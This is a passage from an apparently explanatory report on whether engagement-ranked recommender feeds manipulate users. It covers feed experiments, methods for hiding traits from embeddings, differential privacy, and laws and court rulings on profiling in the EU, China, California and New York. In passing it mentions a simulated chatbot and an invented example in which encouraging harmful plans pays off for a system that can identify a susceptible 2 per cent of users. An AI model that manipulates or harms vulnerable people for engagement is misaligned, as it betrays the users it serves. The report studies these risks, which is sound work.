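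Even if their explanation is right, the recommender discovered a taste people already had, and it did so because the platform had boosted the clips to reduce use. The case therefore isn't evidence of a system acting on an incentive to change its users, though it does show how a recommender that keeps learning can defeat an attempt to reduce use without anyone intending it. The extra hours may well have harmed some people, but the study didn't measure their sleep or well-being.

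### Psychologically targeted messages

The nearest evidence on how much influence feeds would gain by learning their users' psychology comes from research on messages tailored to people's traits. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research, and the findings are mixed. Some advertising experiments found that matching an appeal to people's personalities changed their behaviour substantially. In one set of debates, GPT-4 was more persuasive than its human opponents in about two thirds of trials when it had demographic information about the person it was trying to convince. But in two other experiments with language models, tailoring added little to a good general message.

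Meguellati and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 400 people compared advertisements that a language model and human experts had written for particular personality types. They chose the model's version 51.1 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The model can therefore write such advertisements as well as people can, but the experiment did not test whether matching works, because both versions were written for particular personality types. In the second, 800 people compared advertisements that used general techniques designed to work on everyone, such as appeals to authority or scarcity. They preferred the model's version 59.1 per cent of the time.

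These results apply only loosely to feeds. An ordinary feed can only choose among existing posts, not write a message for someone. But it can show the same person hundreds of posts a day and record each response, while most studies of persuasion test a single message or conversation. It also doesn't need to persuade anyone of a particular view, since any change that keeps a person watching will raise engagement. A small benefit from tailoring one advertisement is therefore weak evidence about what years of tailored recommendations might do.

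### What the experiments miss

These experiments are short compared with the years that people spend on a platform. Piccardi and colleagues altered feeds for a week, and even Stray and colleagues' six months may be too short for slow changes in taste or habit. Most people in the control groups had also used ranked feeds for years, so the experiments measure the effect of changing an established feed, which may be much smaller than the effect the feed originally had on people.

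Average effects can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose hostile posts made 2 per cent of users 30 degrees colder towards the other party and had no effect on anyone else. The average would fall by 0.6 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues could estimate the average only to within about 2 degrees either way, so they would probably have missed this harm. Their sample would have contained about 25 such people, spread over four groups. The simulated chatbot training in the previous section produced harmful behaviour towards the same share of users.

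If researchers knew in advance who was vulnerable, they could recruit enough of those people. Instead, they recruit from survey panels, and participants must agree to install software or stick to a particular feed. Someone who can't stop scrolling at four in the morning may be less likely to sign up or to finish the study.

Effects on the whole network are even harder to measure. An experiment changes what a few thousand people see, while everyone else keeps posting as before. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, politicians, journalists and influencers would probably adapt their posts. Stray and colleagues expect such responses to make their effects larger. Milli and colleagues note a similar problem with the chronological timeline they used for comparison, because the people posting may already have learned to write the kind of tweet that the ranking rewards.

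Simulation can fill only part of this gap. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models what would happen to a network under a chronological feed. In the model, engagement falls on average but spreads more evenly across the accounts people already follow. However, the simulated users see only accounts whose posts they have shared before, so the model can't show users discovering new accounts, which was the most important mechanism in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

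In Luo and colleagues' study, the two groups of users also shared a recommender. What it learned from users who received the reminder could have changed the feeds of those who didn't. That would make the groups more alike, so the reminder's true effect on the platform may be larger than the measured one.

Finally, the researchers can see what a feed shows and how people respond, but not what the system was trained to achieve or how it values each choice. Carroll and colleagues point out that platforms keep this information secret, partly to stop people gaming the system, and that a company that found evidence of manipulation would have good reason not to publish it.

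### The dispute over evidence of harm

Sceptics can make a strong case that claims about harmful feeds go beyond the evidence. The large Facebook and Instagram experiments found no effect. Some later experiments did find an effect on polarisation, but only of a degree or two on a scale of 100, and neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found any effect on well-being. According to research that Stray and colleagues cite, exposure to misleading or untrustworthy content is also fairly rare, so removing it changes little of what most users see.

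Sceptics can add that people often want the content that critics blame the algorithm for promoting. Milli and colleagues cite studies which found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through their own subscriptions or links on other sites. These studies came after many commentators had come to believe that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers step by step to extremist videos.

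The main reply is that most of the null results come from experiments that switched something off. Gauthier and colleagues found effects only when they switched ranking on, and an experiment limited to people who already had a ranked feed would have missed them. They also cite a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook became less polarised. This fits their explanation, because leaving removes the accounts people have come to follow as well as the ranking, but it also removes everything else about Facebook.

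The sceptics have good reason to doubt that engagement ranking is a major cause of polarisation. Nothing here supports that claim, and even switching on X's ranking left polarisation unchanged. But feeds do have some political influence. The share of people holding a view rose by 5 percentage points after seven weeks, and a change of that size would matter in any close election. This result comes from one platform in one summer, though, and the increase seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

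The lack of evidence that feeds harm vulnerable people deserves less weight, because these experiments would probably have missed such harm. Carroll and colleagues argue that precautions are probably justified because nobody can yet rule out unintended manipulation. A sceptic could object that the same reasoning would justify restricting almost any new technology. That objection is weaker for recommenders than for most technologies, because only the companies that run them can carry out the missing studies.

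### Whether any recommender acts on the incentive

In a 2023 talk, *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll asked whether recommendations are enough to manipulate people, and whether real systems will act on their incentives to do so. Later experiments partly answer the first question by showing that changes to a feed can move feelings and opinions without most people noticing, but they don't answer the second. Immediate reactions alone can explain the angry tweets in Milli and colleagues' audit, and Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether the shifts in opinion led people to click more.

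A platform could test this directly by training a myopic and a long-horizon version of a recommender on the same data and assigning users to them at random. If the long-horizon version kept showing people items that they rarely clicked, and those people later clicked more on other things, it would be giving up engagement now for engagement later. The platform could survey users before and after to find out whether the items had changed what they wanted or had only helped the system learn what they liked. The surveys are needed because a good recommender also shows unfamiliar items in order to learn.

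The platform could then retrain the long-horizon version on data adjusted so that the items no longer affected later behaviour. If the retrained version stopped showing those items, the original had chosen them because of their effect on users. Before calling the result manipulation, the platform would still have to ask users whether they endorsed the change once they understood what caused it, since some might welcome a change such as taking up Spanish.

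Even this experiment would miss the slower pressure from live testing. To detect it, the company would have to review years of live tests and check whether the models it adopted had changed their users more than the ones it rejected.

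## Limiting the data a recommender may use

Restricting what a recommender can learn about people doesn't require proof that it manipulates them. A platform can withhold the data that reveal moods and traits, but the recommender can often infer a withheld fact from the data it still has, so most restrictions remove less information than they seem to.

### Five restrictions, from mildest to strictest

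The mildest restriction is to delete sensitive fields, such as gender, age and religion, from users' records. This achieves very little, because other data can reveal the same traits. The film recommenders in the earlier probing experiments never received users' gender, but their embeddings still revealed it. Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, cite research that inferred occupation and political orientation from the items people had interacted with. According to *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Facebook likes, search logs, public Spotify playlists and the advertisements people see all contain demographic signals.

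A platform can go further and stop using passive signals, such as how long someone looks at a post or how fast they scroll. These are probably the best evidence of passing moods. They also make up most of the data on a short-video app, where people like only a small share of what they watch. The likes, replies and shares that remain still show a person's tastes and, through them, traits such as age. They can also show a mood, for example when someone likes ten songs about heartbreak in one night.

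A stricter rule permits only follows, searches and stated interests. The list of accounts a person follows doesn't change when they are tired, so the system can't detect that they are tired tonight unless a search reveals it. Lasting traits remain easy to infer, because people follow churches, political parties and support groups. The list can also preserve the influence of an earlier ranked feed, as Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X suggested.

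A recommender limited to the current session loses the long history that reveals stable traits, but it can still quickly infer a passing state. In the tired-or-alert example, tired users click the clip 80 per cent of the time and alert users ignore it 80 per cent of the time, so the system can identify the state with 80 per cent accuracy after showing the clip once. Limiting the recommender to the item on the screen prevents it from accumulating evidence during the session, though a person who has just opened a video about insomnia has still revealed something.

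Short histories don't guarantee anonymity. *Encoded but Exposed* reports that a few interactions, combined with information about which items are similar, could help re-identify users. Parsarad and Wagner also cite evidence that a few carefully selected interactions are enough for good personalisation. This is encouraging for efforts to limit the data feeds use, but it also means that a few interactions can reveal a lot about a user.

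The strictest option uses no personal data, and some laws now require large platforms to offer a feed without profiling. In the example, such a feed always shows the clip and gets 0.50 clicks per showing. It can still use the hour, which is the same for everyone, and show more clips at night if people tend to be tired then. It can also learn what holds people's attention on average. The provocative item from the ten-step example would still get more clicks in total, even if the system could not tell users apart.

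Limiting a recommender's data takes away its ability to single people out. In the invented chatbot example, encouraging harmful plans was the better strategy only for a system that could identify the susceptible 2 per cent. Without that information, the system does better by being honest with everyone.

KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by an expert working group at Georgetown University, argues that there are alternatives to both today's default feeds and chronological or non-personalised ones. The intermediate restrictions support that view, since each limits a different kind of knowledge about the user. Limiting passive signals mainly makes moods harder to infer, while limiting history mainly does so for lasting traits.

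### The proxy problem

Suppose a platform deletes its record of whether a user is tired but keeps a signal that indicates the right state 80 per cent of the time. Clicks per showing fall only from 0.70 to 0.61. Acting on a signal that is right with probability q yields 0.25 + 0.45q clicks per showing. This is better than always showing the clip only when q is above about 0.56.

Clicks can therefore fall to 0.50 while some information about the state remains. But signals that are useless alone may be useful together. For example, if three signals are each right 55 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, none of them adds any clicks alone, but the majority of the three is right about 57.5 per cent of the time, which is just enough to be worth using. The majority of seventeen independent signals, each right 60 per cent of the time, is as accurate as the single 80 per cent signal.

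To guarantee that nothing useful remains, the permitted inputs must have zero *mutual information* with the hidden state. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X).

X is the permitted inputs and Z is the hidden state. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the state before we know the inputs, and H(Z | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a user is equally likely to be tired or alert, H(Z) is one bit. The 80 per cent signal leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so its mutual information with the state is 0.28 bits. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *LEGO* that when an embedding has zero mutual information with a trait, an attacker can only guess the trait from how common each value is.

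X has to cover all the inputs together. Suppose fast scrolling means tiredness at night but alertness in the morning, slow scrolling means the reverse, and the four combinations of speed and time are equally common. Then neither speed nor time alone gives any information about whether the user is tired, but the two together show it exactly.

Requiring that a recommender's data contain no information about a user's state, such as tiredness, is very demanding. A state that changes what people click leaves traces in their click histories, so the platform has to discard those histories or find a way to remove the traces.

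### Removing a trait from the embedding

Several methods keep the behavioural data but try to stop the user's embedding from encoding a particular trait. In *adversarial removal*, the recommender trains against a probe. Resheff and colleagues attached probes for gender and age to a film recommender. At each step, training adjusts the probe to predict the trait better. It also adjusts the user's embedding p, so that the embedding predicts the person's choices better but makes the probe do worse:

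p ← p − α (∂L₁/∂p − λ ∂L₂/∂p).

L₁ is the error in predicting choices, L₂ is the probe's error, α is the step size, and λ sets the weight given to hiding the trait. The minus sign before λ makes the probe's error grow.

With embeddings of ten numbers and λ set to 0.1, the probe's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 77.0 to 71.3 per cent, no better than always guessing "man". The share of users whose next-watched film appeared in the recommender's top ten fell from 3.05 to 2.88 per cent, a relative loss of about 6 per cent.

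The method can also backfire. With embeddings of 50 numbers and λ at 1, accuracy on gender rose from 77.8 to 86.0 per cent, and Resheff and colleagues suspect that the training steps were too large. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial training in one music recommender raised an attacker's accuracy on gender from 72 to 98 per cent. One possible explanation is that the training rewards an embedding for making the probe wrong, and an attacker can infer gender from a reliably wrong probe by reversing its answers.

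An *information bottleneck* takes a different approach and compresses the user's data X into a smaller representation T. As *Hierarchical Graph Information Bottleneck for Multi-Behavior Recommendation* (2025) sets out, training maximises

I(T; Y) − β I(X; T),

where Y is the behaviour to predict and β sets how strongly to compress. The representation keeps what helps to predict Y and loses the rest. That alone gives no protection against a feed that exploits moods, because tiredness does help to predict clicks. A bottleneck would keep it and discard something irrelevant, such as the colour of the user's phone.

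Designers therefore add a condition about the sensitive trait. *Providing Previously Unseen Users Fair Recommendations Using Variational Autoencoders* (2023) splits the representation in two, puts the sensitive information in one part and recommends from the other. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar, 2026) requires zero mutual information between the representation and the trait. A representation that is identical for everyone meets this requirement but is useless for recommending anything.

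A recommender limited in this way can be useful only if its data can vary in a way that changes the predicted behaviour without changing the probability of the trait. If the 80 per cent signal is the only input, the data cannot vary in this way, and the click rate falls to 0.50. If the data also show a liking for football that is unrelated to tiredness, the system can still use that preference.

Yu and colleagues use an approximate method. They train a neural network to estimate the mutual information between the embeddings and a trait, then adjust the embeddings to reduce it while keeping them close to their original values. The table gives their results for hiding gender in LightGCN, a widely used recommender, on a million film ratings. The attacker's score is the average of its accuracy on men and on women, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. A hit means the top ten recommendations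 included the film the researchers had held back.

| Method | Attacker's score | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.3% | 9.1% |
| Random noise in the embeddings | 66.3% | 3.1% |
| Adversarial removal | 64.2% | 4.6% |
| Reducing mutual information (LEGO) | 51.2% | 8.7% |

Adding noise reduced the recommender's hits by about two thirds and still hid little from the attacker. LEGO reduced hits by about 4 per cent and left the attacker doing little better than guessing. Hiding several traits at once was harder. When LEGO was used to hide both gender and age in another recommender, the attacker's average score fell only from 72 to 56 per cent.

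Feng and colleagues instead pull the embeddings of men and women towards a common distribution during training. On the same film data, attackers could then do no better than chance at identifying gender in any of the three recommenders tested, and hits fell by 8 to 15 per cent. On a large music dataset, an attacker could still identify gender in LightGCN 64 per cent of the time, down from 73. All these losses are in accuracy on stored data, and a live feed might lose more or less engagement. The leakage figures apply only to the attackers tested, and a better one might recover more.

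The bigger obstacle is that these methods need examples labelled with the trait. Resheff and colleagues point out that no method could remove every hidden factor that influences people's choices, because nothing would be left to base recommendations on. A platform that wanted to remove information about loneliness would first have to find out which of its users are lonely, at least in a sample, and so collect the kind of data the restriction is supposed to keep away from the system.

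None of these experiments removed information about mood. Yu's and Feng's teams both used some data from Kuaishou. This data is the closest to a real feed, but the only traits it includes are two encrypted features, so outsiders can't tell what the methods hid. *Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment* (2024) notes that removing one trait also damages others that overlap with it. For example, a recommender that can no longer represent tiredness may be worse at representing a taste for gentle comedies, even in people who like them when wide awake.

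### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much one person's data can affect the output of a computation. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set of outcomes O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε at 1 and δ at 0, no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a person's data as without it.

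Engineers can add the necessary noise at three points. They can add it to each user's data before training, or to the training steps while also limiting each example's influence on them. They can also add it to the finished recommendations, but each further request then uses up some of the protection, and the noise needed to compensate can make the recommendations unusable. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Hayder et al., 2026) tested mixing random films into the recommendations, a simpler method without the formal guarantee. This made gender harder to infer from the list but also made the recommendations worse.

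Differential privacy reduces some recommenders' accuracy much more than others'. Parsarad and Wagner added noise during training and found that one neural recommender lost less than 10 per cent of its accuracy with the privacy parameter ε at about 1. Two older designs lost more, especially for people with niche tastes, and a fourth recommender was even more sensitive to the noise.

Even when its drawbacks are acceptable, differential privacy doesn't stop a system from modelling people accurately. Suppose each phone reports whether its owner clicked a video, with a one-in-four chance of giving the wrong answer. A single report is weak evidence about the phone's owner, and ε is about 1.1. But if 40 per cent of a million users clicked, about 45 per cent of the reports will be clicks, and the platform can estimate the true figure with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points.

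Differential privacy deliberately permits inferences about a person from patterns in the population. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Near, Darais and colleagues define a privacy-preserving analysis partly by its ability to reveal useful information about the population. A group of experts in differential privacy and cryptography titled their response to a paper on the US census *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares what someone can learn about a person from the released data with what they could have learned if that person's information had been removed first. If the conclusion would have been the same either way, the guarantee does not count it as a loss of privacy.

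A recommender trained with differential privacy can still learn that people who skip three lectures after midnight are usually tired, and apply that pattern to anyone who does so, including people whose data it never trained on. Scrambling each user's history makes such inferences harder. But if the guarantee covers only single records, a long history of scrambled records can still reveal a stable trait, just as the million scrambled reports revealed the average. Differential privacy helps against leaks and snooping, but it was not designed to stop a platform from understanding its users.

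### Letting users choose the inputs

The restrictions so far apply to everyone, although people differ in what they want a feed to use. One policy proposal would require platforms to let each person choose which categories of data each kind of recommendation may use. The law would set a minimum level of detail for these categories, so that a company could not, for instance, bundle location with biometric data. Someone could let Facebook use their location to suggest local groups but not to choose advertisements.

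The proposal expressly permits inferred traits. If a system can infer someone's income from their location, it may use that inference even if the person has switched off personal data such as income. Permitting inference makes the rule much easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a field enters the system, but would need probes and labelled data to find out what the system infers. A ban on inference would also rule out most useful data, since almost everything people do online correlates with some trait.

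But the exception leaves the proxy problem entirely unsolved. In the tired-or-alert example, if a user switched off "mood" but left on an 80 per cent signal, the system would still get just over half of the possible gain. The proposal therefore lets people control their records but not what a platform infers about them. It would protect them better if platforms grouped data by what they reveal. A single switch for mood could then turn off viewing times, scrolling speed and time of day together, though the platform would have to test what the remaining data reveal.

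The replies to the proposal were mainly about the rules it was modelled on, the cookie rules associated with the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law), and hardly touched on inference. One critic called these rules among the most obnoxious regulations of the decade and said that complying with the GDPR easily doubles the cost of many software projects. The critic gave no figures for the cost, but described event organisers who could not use confidential complaints when deciding whom to admit, because they would have had to show the complaints to the people they were about.

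The proposer conceded that citing the GDPR was a mistake and that the case for regulation needed more work, but defended detailed control as long as nobody has to make a choice before using an app. The proposal would apply only to companies above a certain size, which partly answers the complaint about costs. But because it leaves the defaults to the platform, people who never open the settings would get no protection, and they may include many of those who most need it.

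### Editable profiles and steering by behaviour

A plain-language profile would let people correct the system's conclusions about them as well as its inputs. The language-model personas described earlier summarise a person's interests in words. A platform could show users this text and let them edit it, for example by deleting "videos about heartbreak" and adding "beginners' Spanish".

How much control a text profile gives users depends on what else the recommender uses. If the profile is its only source of information about a user, the user can read all the personal information it receives. If the system also keeps an embedding of the user's history, deleting a line may change the profile without changing the feed. Users or auditors can check by deleting an interest and seeing whether the recommendations change. Even a text-only system can infer things the profile doesn't state, since mentions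 of toddler songs and cheap recipes suggest a parent with little money.

Without such tools, people have to steer a feed by ignoring what they don't want to see again. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyses how much planning this takes. In the model, the user decides deliberately whether to open an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. The algorithm maximises time spent and infers each user's type from what they open.

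Suppose a tempting video holds someone for 30 minutes and a more valuable one for 10. If the person always opens whichever video is offered, an algorithm that maximises watch time will offer the tempting one. The valuable video brings the platform more minutes only if the person still always opens it but opens the tempting one less than a third of the time.

Each refusal has a cost, because even the tempting video gives the user something. Say it is worth 8 to them and the valuable one 10. Where other users' habits have made the tempting video the default, refusing it means giving up 8 now for 10 at the next step. That is worthwhile only if the user values the next step at more than 80 per cent of the present one. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, which has to exceed

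r_b / (r_b − r_a),

where r_b is the value of the better item and r_a that of the tempting one. Here it is 10 / (10 − 8), or 5 steps. If the tempting video were worth 9.5, it would be 20 steps. A user with a shorter horizon opens the tempting video every time, and the feed goes on offering it.

A button that signals disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it takes some effort, because it lets users reveal what they want without refusing as much of what tempts them. In the same example, if each press lowers the user's payoff by 0.5, the required horizon falls from 5 steps to about 3.9.

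Shirali's results are theoretical. They assume that users know how much they value each item and that the algorithm has fully learned how each type of user behaves. Real users may find it harder to steer their feeds, because they have to guess which of their actions the feed responds to. Someone who can't stop scrolling is also unlikely to plan five steps ahead.

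## Laws that restrict profiling in feeds

The European Union, China, California and New York all limit how a feed may use personal data. The European and Chinese rules let any user turn off personalised ranking, whereas the two American laws make a less personalised feed the default for children. Most of these rules restrict the information that goes into the ranking but not its goal, so a platform may still use the remaining information to maximise engagement.

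### What each law forbids

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 38, these platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. The act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests, behaviour or health. This includes guessing from someone's swiping that they are tired, but not showing everyone in Belgium the same popular videos or, arguably, listing posts from followed accounts by date. Platforms only have to offer the version without profiling, so the profiled feed can remain the default.

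China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, give users a similar switch. Article 17 also lets people choose or delete the tags that a platform uses to describe them, though this has the same weakness as an editable profile if the ranking also relies on an embedding. Article 8 forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, so the rules restrict how a recommender affects users as well as what data it uses.

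California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from showing a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's verified consent. Section 27000.5 of the California Health and Safety Code defines an addictive feed as one that selects or ranks users' posts using information that the user provided or that is otherwise associated with the user or their device. The definition doesn't depend on how the feed affects people, so a feed of gardening tips would count if it drew on a child's viewing history.

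The section lists seven exceptions. A platform may use search terms that it doesn't keep linked to the user, privacy and accessibility settings, technical facts about the device, and signals showing whether the user is a minor. It may show posts the child expressly asked for, including posts by a creator they chose, as long as no other personal information affects the selection and neither audio nor video plays automatically. Private messages, the next item in a creator's existing series, and anything the law itself requires are also exempt.

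The remaining exception in SB 976 covers information that the platform does not persistently associate with the user and that does not concern their previous interactions with other people's posts. A rough location might qualify if the platform didn't store it, but a skipped video would not, even if the platform deleted the record a minute later, because skipping is an interaction. SB 976 is therefore stricter than a rule that limits a recommender to data from the current session.

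But the law restricts only using a child's own data to choose what that child sees. A platform may still show all children the videos that hold most people's attention.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, has a very similar definition and list of exceptions. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, and she published a draft in September 2025. The table shows which signals each law leaves available, as far as its wording settles the question:

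| May the ranking use ... | EU, feed without profiling | California and New York, minors without parental consent | China, personalisation off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past viewing, likes and skips? | No | No | No |
| The accounts a user follows? | Yes, if it doesn't infer interests from them | Yes | Unclear |
| The words of the current search? | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Popularity among all users? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

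None of these laws requires a platform to remove every trace of a hidden state from the permitted data. This makes them easier to enforce, but the permitted data can still serve as a proxy for that state.

### Finding out who is a minor

Until the end of 2026, California's ban applies only when a platform actually knows that a user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, section 27001 of the California Health and Safety Code requires a platform to have reasonably determined that a user is not a minor before showing them a profiled feed without parental consent.

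The California Department of Justice's proposed *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act Regulations* set out how platforms could check whether users are adults. Acceptable methods include facial analysis, identity documents, cryptographic proofs of age and behaviour patterns. Platforms could not rely on users simply stating that they are adults, or make identity documents the only way to prove it. They also could not ignore data suggesting that a user is a minor if they already hold that data for marketing or selecting content.

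A law against profiling children in feeds may lead platforms to profile everyone in order to find the children. Section 27001 limits this by forbidding platforms to use information collected for age checks for anything else and requiring them to delete it immediately after use, unless other laws require them to keep it. It doesn't require them to delete adults' viewing histories, which they may still use to rank posts.

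In the department's example of good performance, the age check wrongly passes at most 1 per cent of children aged 8 to 13, 8 per cent of 16-year-olds and 15 per cent of 17-year-olds. The platform could then give these children profiled feeds. This standard is demanding for any method based on behaviour. The probe of film ratings described earlier, for example, put fewer than half of users in the correct age band out of seven.

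Under the proposal, the platform would have to ask the child for permission to contact a parent before seeking the parent's consent. The child or the parent could later withdraw consent. If a parent agrees to a profiled feed, the law sets a default limit of one hour a day, which the parent can change.

### Whether people choose the other feed

A right to switch off profiling protects only those who use it. About a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were already using X's chronological feed, though the share among all users may differ. X shows its two feeds as neighbouring tabs, and fewer people would probably use an option buried in a settings menu.

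Platforms can also undo a user's choice of feed. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice. The court considered the resets a *dark pattern*, a design that pushes people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. The Digital Services Act forbids such designs.

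California's law makes the restricted feed the default for children, so the protection stays in place unless a parent acts. Adults in Europe, by contrast, get the profiled feed unless they opt out.

### The Commission's cases

The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. The European Commission has used this broader duty to challenge addictive design. In February 2026, it issued a preliminary finding against TikTok over features including infinite scroll, autoplay and the app's highly personalised recommender.

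In July, the Commission said that the designs of Facebook and Instagram violated the act (Moon, 2026, *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*). *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* (Holt, 2026) reported in November that the Commission wanted TikTok to change how its For You page works to protect users' mental health. The act lets companies respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

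The duty to reduce risks can cover more than Article 38, because the Commission can use it to question what a feed optimises for and how it presents posts. It is also harder to apply, because the Commission has to use evidence of a design's effects to argue that the design puts people at risk.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would address addictive design and unfair personalisation, among other subjects. The Commission scheduled the proposal in its work programme for the last quarter of 2026.

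### The free-expression dispute in California

American platforms argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers their personalised feeds. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated content moderation, such as removing or demoting hateful posts, as the platform's own expression. It left open whether the same holds for a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

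NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, challenged SB 976 on behalf of its members. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, largely rejected the challenge in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025). The judges held that some personalised feeds may be expressive, depending on the facts of each one. Meta, Google and TikTok therefore brought separate cases about their own feeds. Meta wrote in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) that it was suing because the Ninth Circuit had made its individual participation necessary.

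On 5 August 2026, federal judge Davila refused to block the law while the cases proceed. His *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) summarised each platform's supposed message as, roughly, "we think you will find this content interesting". He concluded that a feed built on predictions reflects users' perceived interests and expresses nothing of the platform's own. YouTube, for example, shows someone cat videos because the person has watched such videos before, not because its managers think cats are good.

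The companies replied that people design these systems and decide that they should maximise engagement. Davila answered that human involvement cannot give a message to something that conveys none. The companies also said that ranking and moderation are too entwined to separate, but he found that they are separate steps. Moderation applies written rules, such as a ban on hate speech, that reflect moral judgements, and SB 976 lets platforms enforce them.

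This reasoning fits the part of a ranker that forecasts behaviour better than the value model. Nobody at a platform decides that a particular viewer should see cats, but people do decide how much a reply counts relative to a like. In the first section's example, halving the weight on replies moved an angry political claim from first place to second. Such weights can favour some kinds of speech over others, though it is hard to say what message a weight of 8 on replies conveys. Evidence that an owner had set the weights to promote a political view would strengthen the claim to protection, but it would also show that the feed was steering its users.

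The argument that feeds are speech might defeat a law like SB 976, but it could also make platforms easier to sue. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects them from liability for what other people post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court held that this protection did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a "blackout challenge" to a ten-year-old, who died attempting it. The court reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression.

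Users have free-speech rights too, including a right to receive information. The companies argued that searching is a poor substitute for recommendations when a site holds billions of videos. Davila replied that children can still reach the same content by searching. The California Attorney General adds that children can follow or block particular sources and view posts in chronological order.

*A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (Calvert, 2026) criticises the ruling for harming both platforms' rights and children's ability to find lawful content they seem to enjoy. The second objection has some force, because children can't search for a subject they don't know exists. But SB 976 still allows platforms to show children a varied selection of popular posts, and a parent can restore the profiled feed.

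The companies appealed, but Davila declined to suspend the law in the meantime because they had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). They then asked the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement, as MediaPost reported in *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026), and California filed its reply in October. Davila's ruling is preliminary, and he noted that further evidence could still show that the provisions are unconstitutional.

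### Reaching design through liability

Lawsuits over past harm can also lead companies to change their feeds. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a lawsuit over claims that the design of their apps had harmed a young user. Damages give companies a reason to change a harmful design, but engineers still have to work out which signals to stop using and what to optimise instead.

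A New Mexico court had the chance to give such instructions. Also in March, a jury there found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, $375 million in all. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial on whether Facebook and Instagram were a *public nuisance*, the legal term for an activity that harms the community at large. He compared the platforms to a factory and the harm to its pollution.

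New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ruled for the state in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). It ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for repairing the harm over five years, with $420 million of it for treatment. The payment is not a fine, though news reports described it as one. It is in addition to the jury's $375 million.

Biedscheid found that algorithmic recommendations can create harmful feedback loops and that, together with autoplay, infinite scroll and like counts, they make problematic use easier. But he did not order Meta to change the design of its algorithms. He wrote that the state's requests were too vague to measure and would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230 because they would alter how content appears. He also thought it unfair to restrict one company when its competitors use the same features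 and were not in court, and he considered industry-wide rules on such features a task for legislators and regulators. The US Surgeon General had advised companies that year to drop features designed to maximise screen time, including recommendation algorithms.

He did order changes around the feed. For users under 18, Meta must:

- stop most push notifications at night and during school hours
- hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them
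- cap use of Facebook and Instagram at a combined 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day
- explain to new users how a feed can draw them into a "rabbit hole" and how to reset it.

One measure does restrict a recommender, by barring Meta from recommending the accounts of users under 18 to adults they aren't connected with. In an internal test from 2019, teenagers made up 26 per cent of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who try to win children's trust to abuse them. A system can produce this result without a model of anyone's psychology, just by suggesting more accounts like those a person already follows. SB 976 would not prevent these recommendations, because they go to adults and the law restricts the feeds that children see.

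Biedscheid's order came a day after Davila's, and the two judges took nearly opposite views of whether the First Amendment protects personalised ranking. This may be partly because the requests before them differed. Davila was considering an industry-wide law restricting which data go into the ranking. Biedscheid was asked to change what one company's feed displays, without a precise standard for doing so. The courts disagreed in the other direction about like counts. The Ninth Circuit had found California's restriction on them probably unconstitutional, while Biedscheid thought that hiding them barely affected content.

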